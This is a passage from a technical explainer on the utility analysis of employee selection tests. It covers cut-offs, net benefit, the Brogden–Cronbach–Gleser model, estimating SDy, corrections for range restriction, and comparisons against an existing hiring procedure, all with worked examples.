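The rule for a single cut-off assumes that the odds of success rise steadily with the test score, but Curtis's version does not require normal distributions. If the highest scorers are also prone to fail, perhaps from overconfidence, the employer needs an upper limit as well.

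All this applies the theory that Cronbach and Gleser brought to testing in 1957. According to Roach, they showed that a test's value depends on the type of decision, the strategy for making it, the value attached to the outcomes and the cost of testing. They also regarded valuing outcomes as the weak point of the approach. Curtis objected that they had pointed out this difficulty but done nothing to solve it.

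His own solution was to ask Navy personnel planners how badly different jobs needed graduates, and then to work backwards from the cut-offs already in use, assuming they were the best ones. By this method, the tests were worth much more to the Navy than a correlational analysis implied. But the result depends heavily on that assumption, and values inferred from a cut-off cannot show whether the cut-off is right. Working backwards is more useful for questioning the people who chose it. A manager who rejects the bottom tenth in the worked example is acting as if a failure were nearly ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, and can be asked whether that is true.

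The employer can also reduce wrongful rejections by sending the lowest-scoring 100 candidates to a second check instead of turning them away. Suppose the check detects 70% of those who would fail and clears 95% of those who would not, as the second test does in one of Vrieze's examples. If its errors are independent of the first test's, the employer catches eight or nine failures and wrongly rejects only about four people. It misses three or four of the 12 failures it would have caught by rejecting all 100, and it pays for 100 checks. Vrieze warns that valid tests with independent errors are rare, so an employer should expect a smaller benefit.

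### Net benefit when people disagree about costs

Doctors face the same problem when they decide which patients to send for a biopsy. In 2006 Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed *decision curve analysis*, which compares policies under a range of weightings of the two errors instead of just one. The analyst starts with a threshold probability, the risk of cancer at which a doctor would be just willing to order the biopsy. The odds at that threshold give the relative weight of the two errors, so a doctor with a threshold of 9.1%, or odds of 1 to 10, is treating a missed cancer as ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

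For a threshold t, the *net benefit* per patient is

(true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. For the employer, a true positive is a rejected candidate who would have failed and a false positive is a rejected candidate who would not have. At a ratio of ten to one, the net benefit of the screen is 12 − 88/10, or about three per 1,000 candidates. This makes the screen as good as one that caught three failures and rejected no sound candidates. Accepting everyone has a net benefit of zero, and rejecting everyone has one of 50 − 950/10, or −45.

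Net benefit is the gain from the payoff table, excluding the cost of testing, divided by C. Plotting it for different thresholds gives the decision curve. In the worked example, rejecting the bottom tenth is better than accepting everyone if a failure costs more than about 7 times as much as a wrongful rejection, and better than rejecting everyone if it costs less than about 23 times as much. Two managers who put this ratio at 10 and 20 can therefore agree that the screen is better than accepting or rejecting everyone, though they would still disagree about the best cut-off.

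### How far to trust the tail of the model

The 12% used in these calculations is the normal model's estimate for a range where an ordinary validity study has almost no data. Among 100 people, we would expect about five failures, with about one in the lowest tenth of scores. The correlation mostly reflects everyone else, and the model assumes that the same pattern holds at the extremes.

That extension may be wrong because a rare failure can have causes, such as dishonesty or illness, that have little to do with what makes one ordinary worker better than another. Suppose the test predicts performance just as well among the 95% who do not fail but is unrelated to failure. The correlation in the whole pool would fall only from 0.30 to about 0.23, and a study of 100 people would be too small to distinguish the two values. Yet the rejected group would have about the same failure rate as the pool,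 and the break-even cost ratio would rise from about 7 to about 19. If failures are instead concentrated among the very lowest scorers, the bottom tenth might contain 20 of them rather than 12, and the ratio would fall from about 7 to 4.

The employer needs to count failures among low scorers directly, which means hiring without regard to the scores, as in the validity study that Jensen favoured. Even a follow-up of 1,000 people leaves a lot of doubt. If 12 of the 100 lowest scorers fail, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 20%, which puts the break-even ratio between 4 and 13. With 5,000 people and the same 12% failure rate, that range would narrow to about 5.5 to 9.5. To set the cut-off, the employer also needs the failure rate among people who score close to it, which takes even more data.

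Nobody can run that study when a single failure would be a disaster. One alternative is to count lesser incidents, such as a pilot's near misses, but this works only if they have the same causes as the disasters. The other is to start from failures that have already happened, as epidemiologists do with rare diseases. The investigator collects, say, 100 known failures from many organisations and a sample of people who did not fail, then compares the share of each group that scored below the cut-off. Bayes' rule combines the two shares with a separate estimate of the base rate. The scores must date from before the failures, and the organisations must not have used the test to select people, or the records will omit the failures that the test prevented.

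## Valuing the average gain: the Brogden–Cronbach–Gleser model

A payoff table treats all successful recruits as equal. When that is too crude, an employer can use the continuous model instead. Brogden, who worked in the US Army's personnel research section, supplied its formula in the 1940s. Cronbach and Gleser later added the cost of testing, according to *Utility Analysis*, a 2001 review of the field by Cabrera and Raju. Most utility analyses still start from the Brogden–Cronbach–Gleser formula.

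### From a correlation to an average gain

The derivation starts from the regression line for standard scores:

expected z_y = r × z_x

where z_x is the candidate's standard score on the test and z_y is the standard score on performance. If the relationship is a straight line, the errors in these forecasts cancel on average among the people who score above any given cut-off. Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, uses this step to move from individuals to the accepted group:

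mean z_y of those accepted = r × mean z_x of those accepted

An employer that has already tested its candidates can calculate the mean score on the right directly, by averaging the standard scores of the people it means to accept. An employer that is still planning can work it out from the selection ratio (SR), as long as scores follow the normal curve and it accepts candidates from the top down:

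mean standard score of those selected = φ(x_c) / SR

Here x_c is the cut-off and φ(x_c) is the height of the normal curve at that point. The height appears because a group's average score is its total divided by its size, and the total for everyone above the cut-off is the area under x·φ(x) to the right of x_c. The slope of the normal curve at x is −x·φ(x), so that area equals the height of the curve at x_c.

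| Selection ratio | Cut-off (x_c) | Height of the curve | Mean standard score | Gain at r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.84 | 0.280 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.399 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.280 | 1.40 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.175 | 1.75 | 0.53 |

The last column is the mean standard score multiplied by 0.30, expressed in standard deviations of performance. In a spreadsheet, NORM.S.DIST(NORM.S.INV(1−p), FALSE)/p returns the mean standard score for a selection ratio p.

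James Naylor and Lester Shine published a table of these gains in 1965. *The Naylor-Shine Table for Determining the Increase in Mean Criterion Score* appears in the same handbook as the Taylor–Russell tables. An employer with no sensible way to put a monetary value on performance can stop here, because a gain in standard deviations, such as 0.42, is enough to compare two tests for the same job, or to compare the benefit of a better test with that of a larger pool of applicants.

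The formula for the mean standard score assumes a large pool. The best of ten candidates scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, not the 1.75 the formula gives, because so small a pool may include no one far out in the upper tail. Tables of expected order statistics give the right figure for small pools.

### From standard deviations to money

To convert the gain into money, the employer multiplies it by SDy, the standard deviation across candidates of the yearly value of their performance. The full model is

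gain = N × T × r × SDy × (mean standard score of those selected) − C

where N is the number of people accepted, T is their average length of service in years, and C is the cost of testing everyone, including those the employer turns away.

Suppose the employer with 300 places and 1,000 candidates pays an average salary of $50,000, sets SDy at $20,000 and keeps its recruits for three years. The test has a validity of 0.30 and costs $50 per candidate. The recruits' mean standard score on the test is 1.16, so each recruit's work is worth about $7,000 a year more than that of someone chosen at random. Over 300 recruits and three years, the gain is nearly $6.3 million, while testing all the candidates costs $50,000.

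An employer can also use the formula to decide how many applicants to seek. If it doubled its pool to 2,000 for the same 300 places, the selection ratio would fall to 15% and the gain would rise by about $2.1 million. The extra 1,000 candidates would be worth having if the employer could find and test them for less than about $2,100 each. Doubling the pool again, to 4,000, would add another $1.8 million, which would justify spending at most about $900 on each of the 2,000 extra candidates.

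A weak test for an important job can be worth more than a strong test for a routine one. Cabrera and Raju compare two cases in which an employer accepts 40% of applicants. A test with a validity of 0.25 for a job with an SDy of 30,000 gains more than twice as much per recruit as a test with a validity of 0.65 for a job with an SDy of 5,000. They say SDy differs so much between jobs partly because some jobs give people more freedom. The leader of an advertising team can do much better or worse than a colleague, while two assembly-line workers produce about the same. The other reason is that in some jobs even a large difference in performance has little effect on the organisation's results.

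An employer can use the same SDy to compare testing with training. The effect of a training programme, which is the difference in average performance between trained and untrained employees in standard deviations, replaces r times the mean standard score. *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to the R package personnelSelectionUtility, gives examples in which SDy is $50,000 and 100 people stay for three years. A training programme with an effect of 0.50 standard deviations is worth $7.5 million before costs. A test with a validity of 0.35 and a selection ratio of 20% raises average performance by 0.49 standard deviations and is worth $7.3 million.

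The gain from selection belongs to the employer, so such gains should not be added up across a country. A US National Research Council committee made this point in *Evaluation of Economic Claims* (National Academies Press), when it reviewed an estimate that employers hiring through the public employment service could gain about $80 billion a year from testing. An employer gains because it can leave low scorers to other employers. The whole economy has to employ nearly everybody, so testing can raise total output only by matching people to the jobs where their abilities matter most.

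### Thirty per cent of the possible gain

Brogden's best-known result compares a real test with a perfect one. An employer with a perfect test would in effect select on performance itself. If performance follows the same curve as test scores, the best 20% of performers lie on average 1.40 standard deviations above the pool's mean, just as the top 20% of scorers do on the test. Perfect selection would therefore gain 1.40 standard deviations of performance, and a test with a validity of 0.30 gains 0.30 × 1.40, or 0.42. The mean standard score cancels from the comparison:

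gain from the test / gain from perfect selection = r

A test with r = 0.30 delivers 30% of the gain from perfect selection at any selection ratio, not the 9% that r² might suggest.

Brogden states that reading r in this way requires performance to rise in a straight line with test score and the two distributions to have the same shape, though not necessarily a normal one. Calculating the average gain also requires a straight-line relationship, but performance can have any distribution. Test scores must be normally distributed only if the employer works out the mean standard score from the selection ratio. Cabrera and Raju consider the straight-line relationship one of the more critical assumptions and report that the evidence supports it.

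The condition about shape matters when a few people are worth far more than the rest. Suppose the value of performance follows an exponential curve, with many modest performers and a long upper tail. The best 20% of performers are then 1.61 standard deviations above average. A test with normally distributed scores and a validity of 0.30 would gain about 0.42 standard deviations, only 26% of what perfect selection would gain. If the employer accepted half the candidates, the share would be about 35%. The test earns the employer the same amount as it would under a normal curve with the same SDy, but under strict selection that amount falls further short of what perfect selection would earn.

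For cases like this, Brogden proposed calculating the share of the possible gain directly from records. The analyst finds how far the average performance of the people the test selected exceeds the average for the whole group, then divides that by the same figure for an equal number of the best performers. In his example, 51 people have performance scores from 1 to 7, averaging 4.0. The 12 people a predictor selects average 4.9, and the 12 best performers average 6.0, so the predictor achieves about 45% of the possible gain. This calculation doesn't require a straight line or matching curves, but it applies only to the cut-off the analyst used.

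The model needs a performance measure on which a one-unit increase is worth the same anywhere on the scale. Brogden thought this assumption was reasonable for counts of objects produced or errors made. With supervisors' ratings, he said, the researcher would have to judge whether the scale was badly distorted, and probably could not reach a definite answer.

### When a study reports a slope

The product r × SDy in the model is the slope of the regression of value on standardised test score, or the amount by which the expected value of someone's work rises with each standard deviation on the test. If a study reports this slope, the employer can multiply it by the mean standard score without estimating SDy separately. A slope of $6,000 a year gives the same average gain whether it comes from a validity of 0.30 and an SDy of $20,000 or from a validity of 0.60 and an SDy of $10,000.

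Studies often report the slope per point of test score instead, and the employer then has to multiply it by the standard deviation of the scores. In the simulated sales data in personnelSelectionUtility's *Reproducing canonical examples from the literature*, the regression slope is 14,636 per point. The correlation of 0.472 times the SDy of 29,865 is 14,097, which is lower because the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.96 points, not 1. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an employer that forgot to multiply would understate the gain by a factor of 15.

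Starting from a slope also avoids an assumption in most utility analyses. Analysts rarely know the correlation between test scores and the money value of performance. Cabrera and Raju explain that they instead use the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings, and assume the two correlations are equal. Regressing money value on test score measures the relationship directly. The outcome can be in any unit the decision maker cares about, so a regression of the quality of AI teams' work on their models' game scores would also work.

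### Estimating SDy

Few organisations have such a regression. They usually know how many people they will hire and can find a validity coefficient, but their accounts don't include SDy. Cabrera and Raju say this is why employers hardly used Brogden's model for some thirty years.

*Cost accounting* is the most direct method. The analyst counts what each employee produces in a year, multiplies each type of output by its value, and takes the standard deviation of the totals. The personnelSelectionUtility guide gives an example with five employees who each complete between 1,800 and 3,100 transactions, valued at $25 each, and some hours of customer service, valued at $80 an hour. Their yearly output is worth between about $46,000 and $79,000, and SDy is about $12,600. The method assumes that the employer can count everything of value an employee does and knows what each unit is worth. That may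 be possible for a call centre but would be very hard for a research department.

Schmidt and colleagues made the model practical in 1979 by asking supervisors instead. Each supervisor estimates the yearly dollar value of the work of employees at the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of performance. The instructions suggest considering what an outside firm would charge for the same products and services. In a normal distribution, the 15th and 85th percentiles are each about one standard deviation (1.04) from the middle, so the average of their distances from the 50th percentile value estimates SDy. If supervisors put the 15th percentile at $60,000 and the 85th at $140,000, SDy is $40,000.

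This *percentile method* assumes that the value of performance follows a normal curve and that supervisors can judge it in dollars. An analyst can partly check the first assumption by seeing whether the two gaps are similar. The second is harder to defend, because supervisors often give very different values for the same percentile. In a 1986 variant that Cabrera and Raju describe, Burke and Frederick reduced this spread by having supervisors estimate the 50th percentile first, then showing them the average answer before they estimated the other two. The closer agreement doesn't show that the average was accurate.

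A much quicker method is to take SDy as 40% of average salary. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt proposed this in 1982 after reviewing studies of employees' output. Cabrera and Raju report that most of the estimates fell between 40% and 70% of salary, and that Hunter and Schmidt recommended these as low and high values. The personnelSelectionUtility guide instead gives 40% for jobs of low or medium complexity and 70% for complex ones. Both versions assume that differences in the value of performance are proportional to pay.

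The National Research Council's committee found the evidence for the 40% figure, which came from eight studies, to be slight. Six of the studies measured output in jobs such as clerk, nurse's aide and drill-press operator, and the average standard deviation was 16% of wages. The other two used supervisors' judgements for budget analysts and computer programmers, and gave 55% and 60%. The 40% figure therefore lies between two groups of results that differ in both jobs and method. For the jobs that the employment service mainly filled, the committee preferred about 20%.

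CREPID, the *Cascio–Ramos estimate of performance in dollars*, breaks a job into its main activities. The analyst weights each activity by its importance and divides the average salary among the activities in proportion to the weights. Each employee then receives a rating on each activity. Multiplying each rating by the activity's dollar amount and adding the products gives a value for each employee, and SDy is the standard deviation of these values. The method assumes that an average employee's work is worth the average salary, which leaves out any value the employer gets beyond what it pays.

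CREPID's result also depends on the rating scale. In the personnelSelectionUtility guide's example, the salary is $80,000 and the five employees' ratings run from 3 to 5. Multiplying by these ratings values each employee at between $263,000 and $400,000 and gives an SDy of about $56,800, or 71% of salary. If the analyst first divides the ratings by their average, so that the average employee is worth $80,000, SDy falls to about $13,800, or 17% of salary. Analysts should therefore check that the average value is close to the average salary.

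In *Direct Estimates of SDy and the Implications for Utility Analysis* (1992), Brian Becker and Mark Huselid tried to avoid both judgements and salary rules by using company profits. They studied a chain of home-products shops and regressed each shop's return on sales on the performance rating of one of its department managers. An increase of one standard deviation in the rating was associated with a return on sales about 2.5 percentage points higher, or $16,154 a year for the average shop. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised this to $21,970. These amounts are 74% and 100% of the managers' average salary, well above the percentages used in the usual salary rules.

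The estimate is very imprecise, though. It comes from 88 managers, and the standard error of the slope is nearly two-thirds of the slope. A 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from below zero to about 170% of salary. Causation may also run the other way, with managers receiving better ratings because their shops are profitable.

| Basis of the estimate | Jobs | SDy as a share of pay |
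|---|---|---|
| Measured output, six studies | Clerks, nurses' aides, machine operators | 10% to 25% |
| Committee's judgement | Jobs filled by the employment service | about 20% |
| Salary rule | Any | 40%, or up to 70% |
| Supervisors' percentile judgements | Budget analysts, programmers | 55% to 60% |
| Shop profits | Retail department managers | 74% to 100% |

Some of the spread in the table reflects real differences between jobs. Cabrera and Raju cite a 1990 study by Hunter, Schmidt and Michael Judiesch, which found that performance varies more in more complex jobs. In non-sales jobs, the standard deviation of output was about 19% of average output at low complexity, 32% at medium complexity and 48% at high complexity. It was considerably larger in sales jobs. An employer has to convert these percentages of output to percentages of salary before comparing them with a salary rule. If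 the average employee's output is worth twice the salary, 19% of output is 38% of salary.

The methods also give different values for the same job. According to the personnelSelectionUtility guide, CREPID and the 40% rule give similar results in comparative studies, while the percentile method gives values about 1.8 times as large. Cabrera and Raju find the similarity unsurprising because CREPID and the 40% rule both start from average salary. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that either method is correct.

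Even good sales records may not settle the matter. Heinz Holling's 1998 study of German sales agents, described in the package's collection of examples, had direct figures for each agent's revenue. Including four outliers raised SDy from 105,397 to 157,211 Deutschmarks and increased the estimated value of selection by 88%. If those four agents really brought in the revenue, the employer has a reason to include them, but a forecast that depends on four people is risky.

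For the employer with 300 places and an average salary of $50,000, the gain is about $2.5 million if SDy is 16% of salary, $6.3 million if it is 40% and $15.6 million if it is 100%. Testing costs $50,000, so the test is worth using whichever method is used to estimate SDy, but the gain the employer would budget for varies sixfold.

### The Programmer Aptitude Test

Schmidt and colleagues revived interest in the model by estimating what the US federal government would gain if it used the Programmer Aptitude Test to select one year's computer programmers. They put the test's validity at 0.76, after corrections that raised the observed correlation, and used the percentile method to get an SDy of $10,413 a year. The government hired 618 programmers a year, and they stayed for an average of 9.69 years.

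At a selection ratio of 50%, each recruit would be worth 0.76 × 0.80 × $10,413, or about $6,300 a year, more than a programmer chosen at random. The personnelSelectionUtility collection repeats the calculation for the selection ratios in the original paper, leaving out testing costs:

| Selection ratio | Gain in one year of work ($ million) | Gain over 9.69 years ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.1 | 97.8 |
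| 10% | 8.6 | 83.2 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 66.3 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 54.9 |
| 40% | 4.7 | 45.8 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 37.8 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 16.6 |

All these figures compare the test with random hiring. Few tests have a validity near 0.76, but the gain is proportional to validity, so it is easy to rescale. With a validity of 0.30 and a selection ratio of 50%, the 618 recruits would be worth about $15 million more than randomly hired ones over their time in the job.

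Later writers often quote a gain of $5.6 million from this study, but it is not entirely clear what the figure refers to. The personnelSelectionUtility collection identifies it as the $5.67 million gain from one year of work at a selection ratio of 30%. A different calculation gives a result within $6,000 of that. If the government hires 80% of applicants and already uses a procedure with a validity of 0.50, the test adds only the difference between the two validities, 0.26, and the gain over 9.69 years is also $5.67 million.

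The second explanation is much more likely. Schmidt and colleagues reported their results by selection ratio and by the validity of the previous procedure, so a figure for this combination would belong in their table. Hunter and Hunter's *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance* (1984), which shares an author with the original paper, also shows which period the figures cover. They say that the government could save $376 million over ten years by using the test instead of hiring at random, at a selection ratio of 50%. That is $37.6 million for each year's recruits, very close to the $37.8 million in the table for 9.69 years of work and far from the $3.9 million for one year. If the original figures cover the recruits' whole service, the entry for a selection ratio of 30% and random hiring should be about $55 million, and $5.6 million fits only the more cautious comparison.

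The misunderstanding probably comes from the phrase "one year", which in the original describes how long the government uses the test to hire, not how long it benefits from those hires. Treating the $5.6 million as the gain from a single year of work makes the test worth about $9,200 a year per recruit, roughly ten times the $950 a year it is worth when spread over 9.69 years.

Hunter and Hunter's total includes everything that recruits hired over ten years will ever contribute, even after the ten years are over. If each year's recruits started at the beginning of the year, only about $213 million of the gain would have arrived by the end of the tenth year.

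## Checking the inputs: validity, comparison and value

According to the Brogden–Cronbach–Gleser model, the employer with 300 places gains about $6.3 million from its test before costs. The calculation takes a correlation from an earlier study at face value, uses random selection as the comparison, and assumes that everyone who gets an offer accepts it. It also leaves out tax and the delay before the money arrives. The correlation and the comparison are the first inputs to check, because an error in either can turn a gain into a loss, while errors in the money inputs mostly change the gain's size. For this employer, each 0.01 of validity is worth about $209,000 over three years.

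### Observed and corrected validity

A published validity coefficient may be the correlation the researchers observed or a higher figure they calculated from it. Two corrections are common.

The first correction is for an unreliable criterion. Two supervisors who rate the same employees often disagree, and the errors in their ratings lower the observed correlation below the test's correlation with actual performance. The reliability of the ratings is the correlation between the two supervisors' ratings, and the analyst divides the observed correlation by the square root of that reliability.

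The second is for *range restriction*. If the study covered only people whom the employer had already selected, their test scores vary less than applicants' scores do, and this lowers the correlation. Let U be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people in the study. If the employer selected those people on the test itself, the corrected value is

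U·r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.25, the reliability of the ratings is 0.60, and U is 1.4. Correcting for unreliability in the ratings raises the validity to 0.25/√0.60, or 0.32, and then correcting for range restriction raises it to 0.43. For the employer with 300 places, the estimated gain is $5.2 million with the observed correlation, $6.7 million after the first correction and $9.0 million after both.

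The first correction is right only if SDy measures the value of the work itself. Rating errors lower r, but they also inflate the spread of the ratings. If the analyst calculated SDy from those same ratings, as in the CREPID method, the two effects cancel in the product r × SDy, so correcting r alone overstates the gain.

An employer should not correct for unreliability in the test, because it has to select on the scores it gets. The personnelSelectionUtility guide gives an example where an observed correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.45 after correcting for unreliability in both the test and the criterion. Correcting for the criterion alone would give 0.42.

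### The dispute over range restriction

For years, personnel psychologists took their validity figures from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which used corrected values. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that many of those values were too high because earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction.

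Their argument depends on how most validity studies work. In a *concurrent* study, researchers give the test to current employees, whom the employer selected by another method. That selection narrows the range of test scores only to the extent that the old method correlates with the new test. If an employer takes the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation of their scores falls to 0.60 of its original value. If it takes the top half on a measure that correlates 0.50 with the test, the standard deviation falls only to 0.92. About 80% of the studies in several large reviews were concurrent, but reviewers often took U from the few studies in which employers had selected on the test and applied it to all the studies.

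The best-known validity figure for cognitive ability tests, 0.51, began as an observed correlation of 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction with a U of 1.5 raised it to 0.51. A later set of 264 similar studies gave a U of only 1.06.

| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | One setting in ten falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
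| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

Some of these changes have other causes. The new figure for work samples, for example, comes from a more recent set of studies. The last column matters to an employer because validity varies between settings, and the average may not apply to its jobs.

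Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that the old selection method and the new test could plausibly correlate as highly as 0.90, that employers often accept 30% of applicants or fewer, and that the correction method Sackett's group used understates the problem. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, added that restriction differs by type of test. The standard deviation of scores among people in validity studies averages about 0.90 of its value among applicants for personality, but about 0.70 for cognitive ability. They also noted that an employer may have hired on a combined score that included a measure very similar to the new test. A total of two equally weighted, unrelated measures correlates 0.71 with each of them. They argued that missing information about restriction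 does not show that no restriction occurred.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that they favour correction when the necessary information exists. They had objected to guessing that information for old studies that do not record how the employees were hired, and they considered settings with severe restriction uncommon.

The dispute is therefore mostly about facts that nobody recorded, and it continues. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), including Oh, have since published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. Schoen (2023) goes further than either side in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calling the use of corrected validities for selection "a dubious practice".

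An employer can avoid most of this dispute by calculating U from its own records, using the scores of its applicants and of the people in its validity study. Without such records, it can try both sides' figures. For a cognitive test, Sackett's group estimates a validity of 0.31, which the formula above raises to about 0.42 with a standard deviation ratio of 0.70. The employer with 300 places would gain $6.5 million at the lower validity and $8.8 million at the higher, so the dispute affects its budget more than its decision about the test. Sackett and colleagues' estimate rises only to 0.36 even with the highest restriction they consider plausible for a typical concurrent study and a lower reliability for the ratings.

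### Sampling error

Corrections do nothing about chance. To find the range of validities consistent with a study, the analyst converts r to Fisher's z, which is atanh(r), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of cases, and converts the two limits back with tanh. These are the results for an observed correlation of 0.30:

| Cases in the study | 95% interval for r | Gain for the employer with 300 places |
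|---|---|---|
| 41 | −0.01 to 0.56 | −$0.2 million to $11.6 million |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 | $2.3 million to $9.8 million |
| 400 | 0.21 to 0.39 | $4.3 million to $8.1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 | $5.1 million to $7.4 million |

With 41 cases, the number of AI models that Kumar and colleagues scored, a correlation of 0.30 is consistent with both a worthless test and an exceptionally good one. Correcting r for unreliability in the ratings widens the interval. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.60, the limits become −0.01 and 0.72.

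An employer with a small study of its own should combine it with published evidence. The estimates by Sackett's group imply that the validity of cognitive tests varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.14. A local correlation of 0.30 from 41 people becomes 0.39 after correction for unreliable ratings, with a standard error of about 0.19. When each source is weighted by its precision, the published average of 0.31 gets nearly twice the weight of the local result, and the combined estimate is about 0.34.

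### What the test would replace

Hardly any employer hires at random. Sturman and Judge (1995), in *Utility Analysis for Multiple Selection Devices and Multiple Outcomes*, cite figures showing that 97% of organisations check references and 81% hold interviews. The employer should therefore replace r in the formula with the validity of the whole new procedure minus that of the *baseline procedure*, the one it already uses.

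In the personnelSelectionUtility guide's example, a test with a validity of 0.35 gains $7.27 million over random hiring after costs, but only $3.07 million over an existing procedure with a validity of 0.20. The second gain is 58% smaller, although the guide gives the reduction as about 40%, which is close to the share that remains. According to the guide, Michael Sturman found in 2000 that the same change of baseline lowered published estimates by an average of 59%.

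Subtracting one validity from the other is right when the new test replaces the old procedure. If the employer keeps both, it needs the validity of the best-weighted combination:

R = √((r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two validities and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two predictors. Suppose the employer with 300 places already interviews its candidates, and interview scores correlate 0.30 with the test. Using the 2022 validities for interviews, the gains before costs are:

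| Existing procedure | Add the test | Replace the procedure with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $6.3 million | $6.3 million |
| Unstructured interview (0.19) | $2.7 million | $2.3 million |
| Structured interview (0.42) | $0.8 million | −$2.5 million |

The same test with a validity of 0.30 can be worth millions to one employer and do harm at another.

Sturman and Judge worked through a real case at a plant that hired 20 secretaries a year from 600 applicants. The plant already used six tests of office skills and was considering two tests of mental ability. Each new test correlated 0.29 with overall performance, and together they reached 0.38. But the six existing tests had a validity of 0.33, and all eight together reached only 0.40. The two new tests therefore added 0.07, which reduced their estimated first-year value from $98,732 to $15,776. One of them, the Test of Learning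 Ability, added only 0.01 alone. Even that gain is weak evidence that the test helps, since adding a useless test to a best-weighted combination can also slightly raise the combination's correlation with performance in the sample used to set the weights.

A test can also add more than its own validity suggests. Sturman and Judge cite a textbook example in which a test that is unrelated to performance raises the validity of another from 0.60 to 0.69, because the two tests correlate at 0.50. This could happen if a written knowledge test also rewarded fast reading, which the job did not require. A separate measure of reading speed would let the employer adjust the knowledge scores for it.

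They also reanalysed seven earlier studies that had compared a new method with an interview. Comparing the new method with random hiring overstated the value of adding it to the interview by 84% on average. The studies had not reported how strongly the two methods correlated, so Sturman and Judge tried several values.

### Sales records, refused offers and time

SDy should be checked separately, even when it comes from good records. According to the personnelSelectionUtility collection, the four outliers in Holling's sales data raised SDy by 49% and the estimated gain by 88%, from 395,389 to 745,235 Deutschmarks. The gain before costs is proportional to SDy, so the rise in SDy alone can't explain the larger rise in the gain. The outliers may also have raised the correlation, or Holling may have subtracted a fixed cost of about 316,000 marks from both figures. A report should give enough detail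 for a reader to tell which. The employer should also check the same agents' sales in other years to see whether the four are always far ahead or each had one lucky contract.

The next check is whether the chosen candidates will accept their offers. Sturman and Judge cite a recruiting report, which Kevin Murphy used in 1986, in which candidates accepted fewer than 65% of offers in technical fields and fewer than 75% elsewhere. If 30% of candidates decline at random, the employer with 300 places must make about 429 offers. The mean standard score of its recruits then falls from 1.16 to 0.92, which lowers the gain by 21%.

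Murphy also considered what happens when better candidates are more likely to decline. With a correlation of −0.20 between quality and acceptance, the package's adjustment lowers the mean score by about another 0.10, for a total reduction of about 30%. In his third case, the very best candidates nearly always decline. In the package's example of this case, the top 20% of applicants receive offers, and the function returns a mean score of −0.28 for those who accept, which is impossible because everyone in the top 20% scores above 0.84. The function seems to have averaged over all applicants instead of those with offers. Applied only to the top 20%, the same acceptance curve gives a mean of about 1.28, though only 37% would accept.

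John Boudreau's extension of the model deals with costs, tax and delay. For each year t, the analyst multiplies the gain by

(1 + V) × (1 − tax rate) / (1 + i)^t

where i is the discount rate and V allows for costs that rise with output, such as materials or commission. V is negative if such costs absorb part of the extra value. With a tax rate of 25%, a discount rate of 8% and V at zero, the employer keeps 64% of its three-year gain, or $4.0 million of the $6.3 million. The adjustment for costs can matter more. If SDy measures sales and only 30% of each extra dollar of sales is left after costs, the gain falls by a further 70%.

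Inflation is easy to count twice. The personnelSelectionUtility guide combines a "nominal" discount rate of 8% with inflation of 2.5% to get 10.7%. A nominal rate already includes inflation, so this step is correct only if the 8% is a real rate and the forecast gains are in inflated dollars.

If T is the recruits' average length of service, it already accounts for staff turnover. If T is a fixed planning period, the analyst should count how many recruits remain each year. An estimate that also counts replacements for those who leave must include the cost of testing the applicants.

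### The gain from dismissing poor performers

Some versions of the model add the benefit of a probation period. In the personnelSelectionUtility package, a new procedure is worth $2.15 million more than the existing one, after tax and discounting. If the employer also dismisses everyone who performs more than one standard deviation below average in the first year, this adds $3.3 million, for a total of $5.46 million.

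Almost none of that addition comes from the test. The calculation removes everyone more than one standard deviation below the mean of a normal distribution, which leaves an average 0.29 standard deviations above the original mean, and multiplies that figure by SDy and the number of employees. It doesn't use the test's validity, so the package would add the same $3.3 million for a test with no validity. An employer that hired at random could get this benefit by dismissing the same poor performers.

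Sturman and Judge avoid the mistake by calculating the value of each procedure with probation and then subtracting. In their case, the figure for performance after the first year is 0.29 for the existing tests and 0.37 with both new ones, so most of the benefit would arise anyway. Their estimates for the two new tests over ten years, after tax and discounting, were:

| Basis of the estimate | Value of both new tests |
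|---|---|
| Compared with random hiring | $1,447,468 |
| Compared with the six existing tests | $257,824 |
| Also weighting nine separate skills for a fast-paced office | $104,321 |
| Also allowing for refused offers and probation | $118,358 |

The final estimate is 8% of the first, and most of the drop comes from the choice of comparison. Refused offers and probation together raise the value by only 13%.

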